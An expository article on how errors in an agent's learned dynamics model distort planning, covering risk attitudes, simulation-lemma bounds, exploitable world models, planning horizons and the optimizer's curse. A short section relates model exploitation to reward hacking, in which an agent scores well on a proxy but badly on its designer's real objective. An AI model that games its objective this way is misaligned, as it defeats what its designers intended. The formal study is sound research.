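# How errors in an agent's learned dynamics model affect its planning and its attitude to risk

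## The planner, its model and its attitude to risk

A planning agent chooses an action by predicting where each available action would lead and comparing the results. A chess program does this, as does a robot that simulates several routes before it moves. The predictions come from a model of the environment. Unless someone has written down the rules, as in chess, the agent has to learn that model from data. In practice, a learned model differs somewhat from the environment, and the difference can change which action looks best. Some planning methods also make mistakes with a perfectly accurate model, because they evaluate actions as though chance events were more likely to favor the agent than they really are.

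A small example, called the standard gamble from here on, shows both problems. An agent chooses between a safe action, which gives a reward of −2, and a risky one, which gives 0 with probability 0.2 and −10 with probability 0.8. The risky action's expected reward is 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × (−10) = −8, so an agent that wants the best average result should always choose the safe action. An agent might gamble because it has the odds wrong, because it has the odds right but plans as if it could influence them, or because it understands the gamble correctly and likes risk. Its choice looks the same in all three cases, but each needs a different fix.

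### The decision problem in standard form

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains agents by reward, has a standard vocabulary for such problems, which Murphy (2024) sets out at length in *Reinforcement Learning*. A *state* is a description of the agent's situation, and an *action* is something the agent can do in that situation. After each action, the environment moves to a new state and the agent receives a number, the *reward*. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards along one sequence of states and actions.

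Most work discounts that sum. A reward that arrives k steps from now is multiplied by γ^k, where the *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. In Murphy's example γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17, which gives the agent a mild reason to take the shorter route. One can also read γ as the probability that the interaction continues at each step, in which case it lasts roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps on average. This average is the effective horizon, which is 100 steps at γ = 0.99 and 20 at γ = 0.95.

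A *Markov decision process* consists of states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities, where p(s'|s,a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to next state s'. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. The standard gamble is about as small as such a process can be, with one starting state, two actions and three ways to end. It lasts one step, so discounting doesn't affect it.

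To find the best policy, a planner works out the value V(s) of each state, meaning the expected return from there on under the best choices. The values satisfy Bellman's equation:

V(s) = max over a of Σ p(s'|s,a) × [r(s,a,s') + γV(s')]

For each action, the planner adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of the next state, and averages this sum over the possible next states. It then picks the action with the highest average. The transition probabilities enter only as the weights in that average, so nearly every error in how the planner handles chance comes from using the wrong weights.

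An agent that knows the true probabilities can solve the equation by computation alone. Usually it does not know them, in which case it can either learn a policy directly by trial and error or learn a model first and plan with that. As Rawat (2026) points out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, reinforcement-learning researchers use "model" to mean transition probabilities plus a reward function, which is not what economists mean by it. Learning a model is attractive because it requires less data. Murphy cites a robot-hand controller from OpenAI that needed 100 years of simulated experience to learn to manipulate a Rubik's cube by trial and error.

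An agent with a learned model can plan when it needs to make a decision, by searching through possible futures, taking the first step of the best one and then searching again. Or it can use the model to generate imaginary experience in the background and train a policy on that. Murphy describes a weakness of both methods. The policy may lead the agent to query the model about states for which it has no data, where its predictions can be unreliable, and the policy then learns the wrong thing from them.

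### Three sets of transition probabilities

It helps to keep three things apart that discussions of planning often run together.

- The *environment dynamics*, p(s'|s,a), are the real probabilities. In the standard gamble the risky action succeeds with probability 0.2, whatever anyone thinks.
- The *learned model*, p̂(s'|s,a), is the agent's estimate of those probabilities.
- The *planning dynamics*, q(s'|s,a), are the probabilities the agent in effect uses as weights when it evaluates a plan.

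In a textbook planner with a perfect model, p, p̂ and q are the same. The difference between p̂ and p is *model error*. The difference between q and the model the agent believes to be true is *assumed influence over the dynamics*, which can exist even when the model is exactly right.

Suppose first that the agent's model is wrong and gives the risky action a success probability of 0.9. The agent then values that action at 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−10) = −1, which is better than −2, so it takes the risk. An ordinary learning method can produce an error this large. If an agent sets its estimate to the observed frequency, and it has tried the risky action once and won, it will put the probability at 1. One in five agents that try the action once will win.

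Now suppose the agent correctly forecasts a probability of 0.2 but evaluates the plan with q = 0.9. The arithmetic is the same, so the agent makes the same choice. This mismatch arises unintentionally in control as inference, a family of methods that plan by inferring which actions are probable given that the outcome was good. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) traces the problem to conditioning on a marker for success, the "optimality variable". This changes the probabilities of chance events as well as those of actions, and the agent plans with the changed probabilities, the posterior dynamics, as if it could influence those events. Murphy gives the example of a lottery, where your numbers must have come up if you won, but that is no reason to expect them to come up next time.

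| Agent | Success probability in p̂ | Success probability in q | Value it gives the risky action | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate model, used as it stands | 0.2 | 0.2 | −8 | safe |
| Model error | 0.9 | 0.9 | −1 | risky |
| Assumed influence | 0.2 | 0.9 | −1 | risky |
| Model error, pessimistic planning | 0.9 | 0.2 | −8 | safe |

Both agents that gamble in the table expect −1 but receive −8 on average. More data will correct the bad model, because enough trials of the risky action will bring its estimate down to 0.2. It won't help the agent that assumes influence, which has no mistaken estimate to correct. The gaps can also offset each other. In the bottom row, an agent with an overoptimistic model makes the right choice because it plans as if it will be unlucky. Some methods for coping with unreliable models rely on this kind of pessimism.

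### How far apart two distributions are

Two measures of the distance between probability distributions are often used to quantify the error in p̂. The first, *total variation distance*, is the largest disagreement between two distributions over the probability of any single event. For the standard gamble with p = 0.2 and p̂ = 0.9, it is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. This distance is useful in planning because the expected returns under the two distributions can differ by at most the distance times the range of possible returns. Here that limit is 0.7 × 10 = 7, which is exactly the difference between the expected returns of −8 and −1.

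The *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

KL(p‖p̂) = Σ p(x) log [p(x)/p̂(x)]

For the gamble, KL(p‖p̂) is 0.2 × log(0.2/0.9) + 0.8 × log(0.8/0.1) ≈ 1.36, using natural logarithms. KL divergence is zero when the distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Unlike total variation, it depends on the order of the two distributions, and KL(p̂‖p) is about 1.15. It also grows without limit as the model approaches false certainty. If the model puts the success probability at 1, total variation is 0.8, while KL(p‖p̂) is infinite, because the model gives zero probability to failure, which happens four times in five.

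KL divergence matters here partly because ordinary model-fitting minimises it. In the formulation that Murphy presents, a learned model's loss is the KL divergence from the true dynamics to the model, averaged over the states and actions that the agent's policy visits. The maximum-likelihood fit minimises this loss. Because of the averaging, an agent that always chooses the safe action incurs no loss for errors in its model of the risky action, however large they are.

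### Attitudes to risk

The remaining case is an agent that likes the gamble itself. How much an agent likes a gamble can be measured by its *certainty equivalent*, the sure payment the agent would accept in place of the gamble. *Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning with Itakura-Saito Loss* (2025) uses this definition and considers a choice between a sure 0 and an even chance of +1 or −1, which also averages 0. A risk-neutral agent is indifferent between the two. A risk-averse agent prefers the sure 0 and would even accept some sure loss to avoid the gamble. A risk-seeking agent prefers the gamble and would need a sure payment above 0 to give it up.

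In the standard gamble, a risk-neutral agent will give up the risky action for any guaranteed reward above −8. A risk-averse agent might accept −9 to avoid the uncertainty. A risk-seeking agent will refuse some guaranteed rewards above −8, but only a strongly risk-seeking one would refuse −2.

The *entropic value* turns this into a formula with one adjustable number, η:

(1/η) log E[exp(η × return)]

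E stands for the average over outcomes. The formula multiplies each possible return by η, takes the exponential, averages the results, takes the logarithm, and divides by η. A positive η gives good outcomes more weight and makes the agent risk-seeking, while a negative η gives bad outcomes more weight and makes it risk-averse. As η approaches 0, the formula gives the plain average. For the coin toss, η = 1 yields about +0.43 and η = −1 about −0.43. For the standard gamble, η = 1 yields log(0.2 + 0.8 × e^−10) ≈ −1.61. This is better than −2, so the agent gambles even though its model is correct and it does not assume it can control the outcome.

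When η is small, the entropic value is approximately

mean + (η/2) × variance

The variance of the standard gamble is 16, so the approximation is −8 + 8η. At η = 0.1 it gives −7.2, which is tolerably close to the exact value of −7.05. At η = 1 it gives 0, the best possible outcome of the gamble, while the exact value is −1.61. *Deep Hedging* (2022), which applies reinforcement learning to financial portfolios, notes that the mean-and-variance form is equivalent to the full one when returns follow a normal distribution. A bet with two outcomes is far from normal, so the approximation is suitable there only for small η.

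Planners favour this way of scoring risk over others because it satisfies its own version of Bellman's equation, so an agent can compute it backwards one step at a time. According to *Deep Hedging*, the simple average is the only other utility with the consistency over time that makes this possible.

Papers differ on the sign of the risk parameter. *RAPTOR* (2021), a paper on risk-aware planning, also uses the convention above, in which positive η means risk-seeking. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes the lack of consensus and uses a positive parameter for risk aversion. Control engineering papers tend to work with costs, which the agent tries to minimize, and this reverses the sign of the variance term. In *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021), for example, a preference for risk appears as variance subtracted from the average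 cost. Before comparing two papers, it helps to check the sign in each on a simple bet.

An agent that prefers risk is different from one that assumes it can influence chance, but the two are mathematically very similar. *Risk-sensitive control as inference with Rényi divergence* (2024) notes that the step-by-step calculation in control as inference resembles the Bellman equation of risk-seeking control, even if the agent's designer never asked for risk-seeking. The parameter η then becomes a setting that one can try to change.

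### Chance and model uncertainty

So far, "uncertainty" has meant not knowing whether the risky action will succeed. An agent can also be unsure of the odds. *Chance* is the randomness that remains when the agent knows the dynamics perfectly. *Model uncertainty* is ignorance of the dynamics, and data can reduce it.

Murphy represents model uncertainty as a probability distribution over the unknown parameters, which the agent updates by Bayes' rule as it observes results. An agent with no experience of the risky action might treat every success probability between 0 and 1 as equally plausible, which gives an average of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.29. After ten tries and two successes, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.12. After a thousand tries and two hundred successes, the average is 0.20 and the standard deviation 0.013, so little model uncertainty remains. But the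 payoff of the next try still has a standard deviation of 4, the square root of the variance of 16, and more data won't reduce it.

The distinction can make no difference to a single decision. Suppose one agent is certain that the risky action succeeds with probability 0.5, while another thinks the game is rigged so that the action either always succeeds or always fails, and considers the two equally likely. Both value one play at −5. If the game repeats, only the second agent can learn from a try. After one try, it knows whether to gamble every time or never again, so that try is worth something to it beyond the payoff.

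An agent can also have different attitudes to uncertainty from chance and uncertainty about its model. *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2019) starts from the same exponential formula but adds a belief over possible models and defines the agent's utility in relation to that belief. Such an agent could be indifferent to the spread of outcomes that chance produces and still avoid actions whose odds it does not know.

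## When a model error changes which policy looks best

An agent with a wrong model can misjudge how well a policy will do, but its behavior changes only if it misjudges which of two policies is better. In the standard gamble, an agent that puts the success probability at p̂ values the risky action at −10 × (1 − p̂), which beats the safe −2 only when p̂ is above 0.8. The risky action's true value is −8. At p̂ = 0.79 the agent values it at −2.1, which is 5.9 too high, but it still plays safe, so the error doesn't reduce its average reward. At p̂ = 0.81 the estimate is −1.9, which is 6.1 too high, and the agent gambles, getting 6 less on average each time than if it had played safe.

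The margin between the two actions is 6, and the agent's choice changes once its error in favor of the risky action exceeds that margin. Undervaluing the risky action does no harm here. An agent that thinks it never succeeds undervalues it by 2 and still correctly chooses the safe one. If the safe action's value were −7.9, the margin would be only 0.1, and a tiny error that pushed p̂ above 0.21 would make the agent choose the risky action. That mistake would reduce its expected return by only 0.1.

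### Tiny errors that matter and huge ones that don't

*Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example of each kind. In one task, two actions can each lead to a good state with a reward or a bad state with none. Action A reaches the good state with probability 1/2, and action B with probability 1/2 − e/2. The learned model is right about A but gives B a probability of 1/2 + e/2. The total variation distance between model and environment is e, and however small a positive e is, the model ranks B above A even though A is better.

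In the opposite example, each state has two features, only one of which affects the reward. The other could be the color of a wall. The model predicts the feature that affects the reward perfectly but always gets the color wrong, so it gives zero probability to every state that can occur. The total variation distance is 1, the largest possible, yet every policy has the same value in the model as in the environment.

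An identity in the same paper explains how this can happen. If the model has the rewards right, the error in a policy's value is the sum, over the steps of the task, of

(average of V̂(s') under p) − (average of V̂(s') under p̂)

where V̂ is the value that the model gives to the next state, and the sum is averaged over the states and actions that the policy really visits. Moving probability between two states of equal value changes nothing. A test based on total variation can't see this, so it would reject the model with the wrong wall colors even though that model is perfectly good for planning.

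Zhu and colleagues therefore judge one comparison at a time. Their rule accepts a new policy over a reference policy only if its predicted advantage is larger than the possible combined error in the two predictions. In the standard gamble, an agent with p̂ = 0.9 predicts an advantage of 1 for gambling. If the agent's error bound on p̂ is 0.7, the predicted value of gambling could be 7 too high, so the rule keeps the agent on the safe action. The same model might still be accurate enough to compare policies whose predicted values differ by more.

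In simulated worlds with 16 states and four actions, the rule cut harmful uses of the model from 5.10% to 0.30% over 11,520 requests. The researchers also tried a calibrated version of the rule on language-model agents that call software tools, with a second model predicting what each call would do. Llama-3.1-8B alone succeeded on 69% of tasks in BFCL v4, a function-calling benchmark. It succeeded on 23% when it accepted every revision proposed with the predictive model, and on 78% with the rule. The paper is still under review, and the calibration assumes that new requests resemble the ones used to set the threshold.

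An agent's poor results aren't enough to establish whether its model is at fault. Zhu and colleagues construct an agent that considers only two of its three actions. Its model predicts that both will fail, so it always takes the first, which always fails. The third action would always succeed. If the second would usually succeed too, a correct model would have led the agent to choose it. If the second would never succeed, the agent fails because its search is too narrow. The record of failures is the same in both cases, no matter how long the agent runs, and the only way to distinguish them is to try the second action.

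### Why value errors grow with the horizon

The standard gamble uses one probability once. In a longer task, the agent applies its model at every step, so an error in predicting the next state carries into every later prediction. The *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh introduced in work on exploration, puts an upper bound on the total error. Lobel and Parr (2024) give the original lemma and a tighter version in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*.

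Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the model has them exactly right, and its transition probabilities are never off by more than δ in total variation. Write H for the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ). For any policy, the original lemma gives

|value in the environment − value in the model| ≤ H(H − 1)δ

The limit grows roughly with the square of the horizon because the model can predict the wrong next state at about H steps, and each error can affect about H steps of later reward. With δ = 0.01, the limit is 0.9 at a horizon of 10. At a horizon of 100 it is 99, which makes the lemma almost uninformative because no policy can earn more than 100 in total. With δ = 0.02, the limit at that horizon would be 198, which is more than the largest possible difference in reward.

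Lobel and Parr traced the problem to the way the usual proof adds up errors. It assumes that the model can misplace another δ of probability at every step, until it has misplaced more than all of it. They instead track the *overlap*, the probability on which the environment and the model still agree. Each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − δ of the overlap, so at least (1 − δ)^t remains after t steps. It can shrink towards zero but never below. Summing over time gives

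|value in the environment − value in the model| ≤ H(H − 1)δ / (1 + (H − 1)δ)

This is almost the same as the original for small errors, but at H = 100 and δ = 0.01 the limit falls from 99 to about 50.

A two-state example proves that no better general bound is possible. In the environment, the agent always stays in its starting state and receives a reward of 1 at every step. In the model, it has a 1% chance at each step of falling into a state where it receives no reward and cannot leave. With γ = 0.99, the starting state has a value of 100 in the environment and about 50 in the model. The model error acts like a reduction in the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.99 × 0.99, which roughly halves the effective horizon.

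The same bound implies that an agent that picks the best policy according to its model can lose at most twice the value error, because the model may overestimate the chosen policy's value by that much and underestimate the best policy's value by the same amount. Overestimation is a particular danger because it makes a policy more likely to be chosen. However, the bound does not show whether the model ranks the policies incorrectly.

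### When two models rank policies differently

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) starts from the ranking. Write J_p(π) for the expected return of policy π in the environment and J_p̂(π) for its expected return in the model. The model is *exploitable* if there are two policies π and π' such that

J_p(π) > J_p(π') and J_p̂(π') > J_p̂(π)

In other words, π is better in the environment and worse in the model. The definition depends on the reward function and on the set of policies being compared. There are two harmless alternatives. The model and the environment may be *equivalent*, meaning they rank all the policies in the set identically, or one of them may be *trivial*, meaning it gives every policy the same return. The standard gamble can be an example of all three cases, depending on p̂. With p̂ = 0.5, gambling less often is better in both the model and the environment, so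 the two are equivalent. With p̂ = 0.8, both actions are worth −2 in the model, so the model is trivial. With p̂ = 0.9, gambling less often is worse in the model but still better in the environment, so the model is exploitable.

The paper's main result is that every pair of models that is neither trivial nor equivalent is exploitable, provided the policy set contains an open subset. This means the set includes some policy and all slight variations on it, made by shifting a little probability from one action to another. The set of all policies that can randomize meets this condition, but a short list of policies doesn't.

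This may sound like a tautology, since two rankings that aren't identical must disagree somewhere. But they could disagree only about ties, with two policies equal under one model and unequal under the other, and that wouldn't count as an inversion. The theorem rules this out. Its proof uses the gradient of the return, which is the change in the policy's action probabilities that raises the return fastest. There are three possibilities at any given policy:

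- If the gradients in the model and the environment point in different directions, some change to the policy raises one return and lowers the other. A small step in that direction and a small step back give two policies with opposite rankings.
- If the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, the same construction works.
- If they point in the same direction throughout the open subset, the two models must rank all policies identically, so they are equivalent.

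The last case is the hardest, because agreement in one small region has to imply agreement everywhere. This holds because the return is a ratio of two polynomials in the policy's action probabilities. If the gradients of two such functions line up throughout a small region, they line up everywhere.

Adding a third action to the standard gamble shows how easily a model can become exploitable. The new action always gives a reward of −5, and the agent believes that the risky action succeeds with probability 0.4.

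| Policy | Return in the environment | Return in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −2 | −2 |
| Always the new action | −5 | −5 |
| Always risky | −8 | −6 |
| Risky 60% of the time, otherwise safe | −5.6 | −4.4 |

The model ranks all three actions correctly, but it is exploitable because it ranks the mixed policy above the new action when the mixed policy is actually worse. To be equivalent to the environment, the model would have to get the relative sizes of the gaps between actions right as well as their order, which a learned model will rarely do by accident.

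### The link to reward hacking

*Reward hacking* is a similar problem in which the agent has the wrong reward function instead of the wrong dynamics, and scores well on a proxy for what its designer wants but badly on the real objective. Skalse and colleagues defined it in 2022 as an inversion between two reward functions in one environment, and proved that such inversions are unavoidable on policy sets with an open subset. The 2026 theorem covers both problems because its proof requires only two ways of assigning returns to policies.

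Any exploitable model can be turned into a case of reward hacking. Suppose π is better than π' in the environment but worse in the model. We can keep the real dynamics and define a new reward for each state-action pair, equal to how much more often π' visits that pair than π does. Then π' scores higher than π under the new reward but lower under the original one.

The reverse doesn't always work, because reward hacking can be possible where no error in the dynamics model can be exploited. For example, one reward function might give a reward of 1 whenever the agent goes left, and another might give 1 whenever it goes right. Always going left is the best policy under the first and the worst under the second, so this is a case of reward hacking. But the return depends only on which actions the agent takes, not on the transition probabilities. For either reward function, every dynamics model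 therefore ranks the policies in the same way, and a model error can't change which one looks best.

The two problems also differ when the agent chooses from a short list of policies. Skalse and colleagues showed that, under mild conditions, a reward function always has some useful proxy without inversions. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition that their proof relied on but their theorem didn't state, then shows that no such guarantee holds for dynamics. Its counterexample has two states and three policies, and every possible model ranks those policies identically, so no model can change the ranking while avoiding inversions. It is an open question whether some simple condition would guarantee such a model in other tasks.

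### Does the inversion involve the policy the agent would choose?

One could object that it may not matter whether the model is exploitable. In the example with three actions, the agent still picks the safe action, which is the right choice. The two policies in the wrong order are both bad, and a competent planner wouldn't choose either.

The paper's partial answer is that the theorem also holds if we consider only near-optimal policies, or only policies that are close to deterministic. So the inversions aren't confined to bad or highly random policies. But if every policy in a set is within 0.1 of the best in the environment, choosing the wrong one loses at most 0.1. The paper acknowledges that small, rare inversions probably don't matter much in practice, and proposes a weaker definition. A model is *ε-exploitable* if it ranks two policies in the wrong order, with a gap of more than ε in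 both the model and the environment. In the example above, the largest gap that any wrongly ordered pair has in both is 0.6, so the inversions aren't a problem for a designer who can tolerate gaps of that size.

This definition leads to a positive result. For any ε and δ there is a *safe horizon*, within which no model with error δ can be ε-exploitable:

H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

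The formula follows from Lobel and Parr's bound. If one policy's return is higher than another's by more than ε in the model but lower by more than ε in the environment, the two gaps add up to more than 2ε. Each policy's return differs between the model and the environment by at most the bound, so the bound must be larger than ε. Setting the bound equal to ε and solving for H gives the safe horizon.

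If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total variation δ is 0.01 and the tolerated inversion ε is 1, the safe horizon is (2 + √400)/2 = 11 steps. The paper also gives a simpler, slightly stricter rule, √(ε/δ), which yields 10 steps.

| Model error δ | Safe horizon for ε = 1 | Square-root rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 32.6 | 31.6 |
| 0.0001 | 101 | 100 |

Planning safely over a horizon about ten times as long requires a model 100 times as accurate, which takes far more data. If an event has probability 0.2, estimating that probability with a typical error of 0.01 takes about 1,600 observations, and reducing the error to 0.0001 takes about 16 million. Many practical tasks use a discount factor of 0.99, which corresponds to a horizon of 100, and few learned models are close to accurate enough for the guarantee to apply there.

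That doesn't mean they will fail, because the guarantee covers the worst case and most models aren't the worst case. The paper compares the bound with the actual size of the inversions for a three-state task with a discount factor of 0.9. One model with a total variation of 0.81 had a largest inversion of 0.66, while another with a total variation of 0.64 had one of 4.35. The bound was close to 9 for both, which was far too high for the first model, and it ranked the two in the wrong order.

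The worst case does exist, though, which answers the objection. Suppose an agent is in a state that gives a reward of 1 per step, and it has two actions there. One keeps it in place, while the other has a 1% chance of moving it permanently to a state with no reward. If the model swaps the two actions' transition probabilities, an error of only 1 percentage point, it ranks the two policies in the wrong order and the agent chooses the worse one. Over 100 steps, the agent then earns about 63 on average instead of 100.

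A model that isn't ε-exploitable can still lead the agent to lose much more than ε, because the agent acts on any predicted advantage, however small. In the standard gamble with p̂ = 0.81, the model predicts that the risky action is better by 0.1, so the agent takes it, but it is actually worse by 6 per play. The definition counts the smaller gap, so this model isn't ε-exploitable for any ε above 0.1. Within the safe horizon, however, the loss is at most 2ε, because the value error there is at most ε.

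### Why a shorter horizon can work better

If errors build up over the horizon, an agent with a poor model might do better by looking less far ahead, even when the distant future matters. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) distinguish the discount factor that defines the task from the one the agent uses to plan. People had usually lowered the planning discount factor to save computation, but they showed that lowering it can also improve the policy of an agent with a poor model.

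They explain this as overfitting, the tendency of a flexible method to fit noise in a small dataset. For a fixed reward function, they count the policies that could be optimal under some set of transition probabilities. At a discount factor of 0 there is only one, barring ties, because the agent takes the highest immediate reward and ignores the model. As the discount factor rises, policies are added to this set but never removed, and it eventually includes almost every policy. In a task with ten states and two actions, it grows from 1 to at least 256 out of a possible 1,024. With more candidates, one is more likely to look good because of noise in the data.

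Their bound on the loss from planning with a learned model has two parts. For rewards between 0 and 1, it is

loss ≤ (H_task − H) + 2H² × √(log(2 × |S| × |A| × |Π| / α) / 2n)

Here H_task is the horizon of the task, H is the horizon the agent plans with, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, |Π| is the number of candidate policies, and n is the number of observations of each action in each state. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − α. The term H_task − H is the loss from planning over a shorter horizon than the task's, which falls as H increases. The other term is the loss from model error, which rises with H and falls as n increases. Together they favor an intermediate horizon that gets longer with more data.

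The bound explains the pattern better than it predicts the numbers. In a task with ten states and two actions, using the bound to choose a planning horizon gives fewer than ten steps until there are roughly 10,000 observations of each action in each state. Jiang and colleagues saw the effect with far less data. They generated 1,000 random tasks of this size with a discount factor of 0.99, and fitted models to between 5 and 50 short sequences of random actions. The best planning discount factor could be well below 0.99, and it tended to rise as they added data. In a related test, performance in the model kept improving as the planning horizon grew, while performance in the real task improved at first and then got worse.

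*Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Abel and colleagues, 2018) named this problem "planner overfitting" and again found that intermediate discount factors gave the tightest bound for intermediate amounts of data. *HaM-World* (2026) found a similar pattern in a planner that simulates many sequences of actions in a learned model, acts, and then plans again from what it observes. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on all four tasks. Extending it to 20 steps reduced returns on three of them, by 8.8% to 85.8%. Some of that drop may come from the search, because longer action sequences are harder to optimize.

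A shorter horizon helps only with errors that build up over time. In the one-step standard gamble, for example, an agent with p̂ = 0.9 will take the risk at any discount factor. Similar reasoning applies to short model rollouts, which limit how far the agent simulates from a real state.

### Models that only need to be right about values

Errors that don't affect any decision, like the wrong wall colors in the model, may not be worth removing. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, propose judging a model instead by the calculations the agent will use it for.

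In Bellman's equation, the agent takes a function v that gives each state a value, averages v over the next states, and adds the immediate reward. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of functions if this calculation gives the same answer in both models for every policy and function in the sets. If the sets include a policy and its true value function, a value-equivalent model gives that policy exactly the right value. A planner can't exploit such a model on the policies it covers, even if the model predicts the next state very badly.

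The chosen sets of policies and functions determine how much the model can leave out. When the sets are small, many models are value equivalent to the environment, and the designer can choose the simplest. Adding policies or functions can rule out some of these models. Once the sets include all policies and all functions, only the true model is left. In a task with ten states and two actions, two sufficiently different policies and ten independent functions are enough to determine the dynamics completely.

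Ordinary model-fitting doesn't account for how errors affect planning. Grimm and colleagues prove that the maximum-likelihood model can fail to be value equivalent even when a value-equivalent model was available. For example, a small model might be able to learn to predict either the color of the wall or the feature that determines the reward, but not both. If the color is easier to predict, maximum-likelihood training may favor it, even though knowing the color doesn't help the planner. The follow-up paper, *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), makes the same criticism of classical model learning. Grimm and colleagues argue that their principle helps to explain the success of MuZero, a system that learned to play Go, chess and Atari games with a model trained for planning.

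The weakness of this approach is that planning produces new policies. A model that is right about the policies in its set may be wrong about the next one the agent considers, and then inversions are possible again.

Value equivalence also depends on the agent's attitude to risk. Suppose a model replaces the risky action in the standard gamble with a certain payment of −8. The model gives the right average return, so a risk-neutral agent using it will choose correctly. But a risk-seeking agent that maximizes entropic value with η = 1 values the real gamble at −1.61 and takes it. With this model, it would value the risky action at −8 and choose the safe one. To work for this agent as well, the model would have to give the right average for exp(η × return).

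## Why planners pick policies that the model overrates

If a model overrates some policies and underrates others, with no overall tendency in either direction, it will still tend to overrate the policy the agent chooses. The agent follows the policy with the highest predicted return, and a policy is more likely to rank first if the model has overrated it. Smith and Winkler (2006) described this problem in *The Optimizer's Curse* for decision analysis, where people rank alternatives by their estimated value and choose the one ranked highest.

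### The optimizer's curse

Suppose an agent must choose among ten actions that are all worth exactly 0. It estimates each value with an independent, normally distributed error that has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten averages about 1.54. If the agent picks the action with the highest estimate, it therefore expects about 1.54 on average and gets 0.

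On average, an agent overrates the action it picks whenever its value estimates are unbiased and noisy enough that a worse action could get the highest estimate. The highest estimate is always at least as high as the estimate for the best action, and that estimate is correct on average. So the highest estimate is, on average, at least the best action's true value, and the action the agent picks can't be worth more than that.

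In this example the agent gets less than it expected, but its choice loses it nothing because all the actions are equally good. It does lose reward if its estimates are more accurate for some actions than for others. Suppose it knows that one action is worth 0.5, and has nine others that are worth 0 but whose estimates have errors of standard deviation 1. It picks the known action only if all nine estimates fall below 0.5. Each does so with probability 0.69, so all nine do with probability 0.69^9, or about 0.04. The other 96% of the time, the agent picks an action that it expects to be worth about 1.53 on average, and gets 0.

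| Poorly modeled actions, all worth 0 | Average of their highest estimate | How often the known action worth 0.5 loses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 31% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 67% |
| 9 | 1.49 | 96% |
| 30 | 2.04 | over 99.9% |

A planner that searches through thousands of action sequences compares far more than ten candidates, but the model's errors on them aren't independent. Similar plans pass through similar states, so their errors tend to be similar, and an error that all the plans share doesn't affect their ranking. If every pair of errors in the ten-action example had a correlation of 0.75, the average winning estimate would be 0.77 instead of 1.54.

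The curse is also weaker when the options differ in true value. Smith and Winkler simulated a choice among three options with errors of standard deviation 1. Their original figures were too low, and Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected them. When the three true values are equal, the average disappointment is 0.85. When they are 1 apart, it is 0.54 (the original paper had 0.22), even though the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time. When they are 3 apart, the decision-maker picks the best option 98% of the time and the average disappointment falls to 0.07.

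The same thing can happen in the standard gamble if the agent has the safe action and ten different risky ones, each with a 0.2 chance of success. The agent tries each risky action once and uses the observed frequency of success as its estimate of that chance. Each risky action then has an estimated value of 0 with probability 0.2 and −10 with probability 0.8, which averages to the correct −8. But there is an 89% chance that at least one of the ten succeeds, in which case the agent will choose a risky action, expecting 0 and getting −8 on average. If it tries each action three times, the chance of this mistake falls to about 8%.

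### Drawn to the unknown without a taste for risk

An observer might conclude that this agent likes risk, since it keeps passing over a sure −2 for a gamble. But it ranks actions only by their predicted average return and gives no credit for a wide spread of outcomes. Several things distinguish it from a risk-seeking agent:

- If it learns the true odds, it will play safe. A risk-seeking agent with an η of 1 will still gamble.
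- Its predictions are wrong. The risk-seeking agent can correctly forecast an average of −8 and gamble anyway, so it has no reason to be surprised by its results.
- It is drawn to actions whose value it has estimated badly, even if chance plays no part in them. An action that always pays the same amount can attract it if the agent has misjudged the amount.
- The attraction grows with the number of poorly understood options. For an agent that knows the odds and likes risk, ten copies of the same gamble are no more attractive than one.

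The remedy also differs, since Smith and Winkler recommended Bayesian methods, which adjust each estimate according to how unreliable it is. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post, traces the term to their paper and mentions a second paper that used the same kind of analysis a year later.

Suppose the agent knows from experience that the true values of poorly modeled actions vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5. If its estimates have errors of standard deviation 1, then by Bayes' rule it should multiply each estimate by 0.5²/(0.5² + 1²) = 0.2. An estimate of 1.53 becomes about 0.31, which is less than the known action's value of 0.5. The agent will still choose one of the nine poorly modeled actions about 11% of the time, but only when that action's raw estimate is above 2.5, and the chosen action's true value will on average equal its adjusted estimate.

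This agent is still risk-neutral. It has become more careful because it makes better use of what it knows, but the adjustment depends on a reasonable estimate of how much the true values vary. An agent that assumed a standard deviation of 2 when the real figure was 0.5 would multiply its estimates by 0.8 and remain far too optimistic.

### Early evidence from learned models

Engineers ran into this problem long before deep learning. In *Exploiting Model Uncertainty Estimates for Safe Dynamic Control Learning*, Schneider (1996) used a simulated cart with a pole balanced on it. The task was to move the cart to a target position as quickly as possible without dropping the pole. A simple linear controller could do this from up to 10 units away, but slowly.

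Schneider used that controller to collect 50 data points near the target, fitted a more flexible model to them, and computed the policy that would be best if the model were correct. This policy worked from 12 units away but crashed from further out. The path that looked best in the model went far outside the region where Schneider had collected data.

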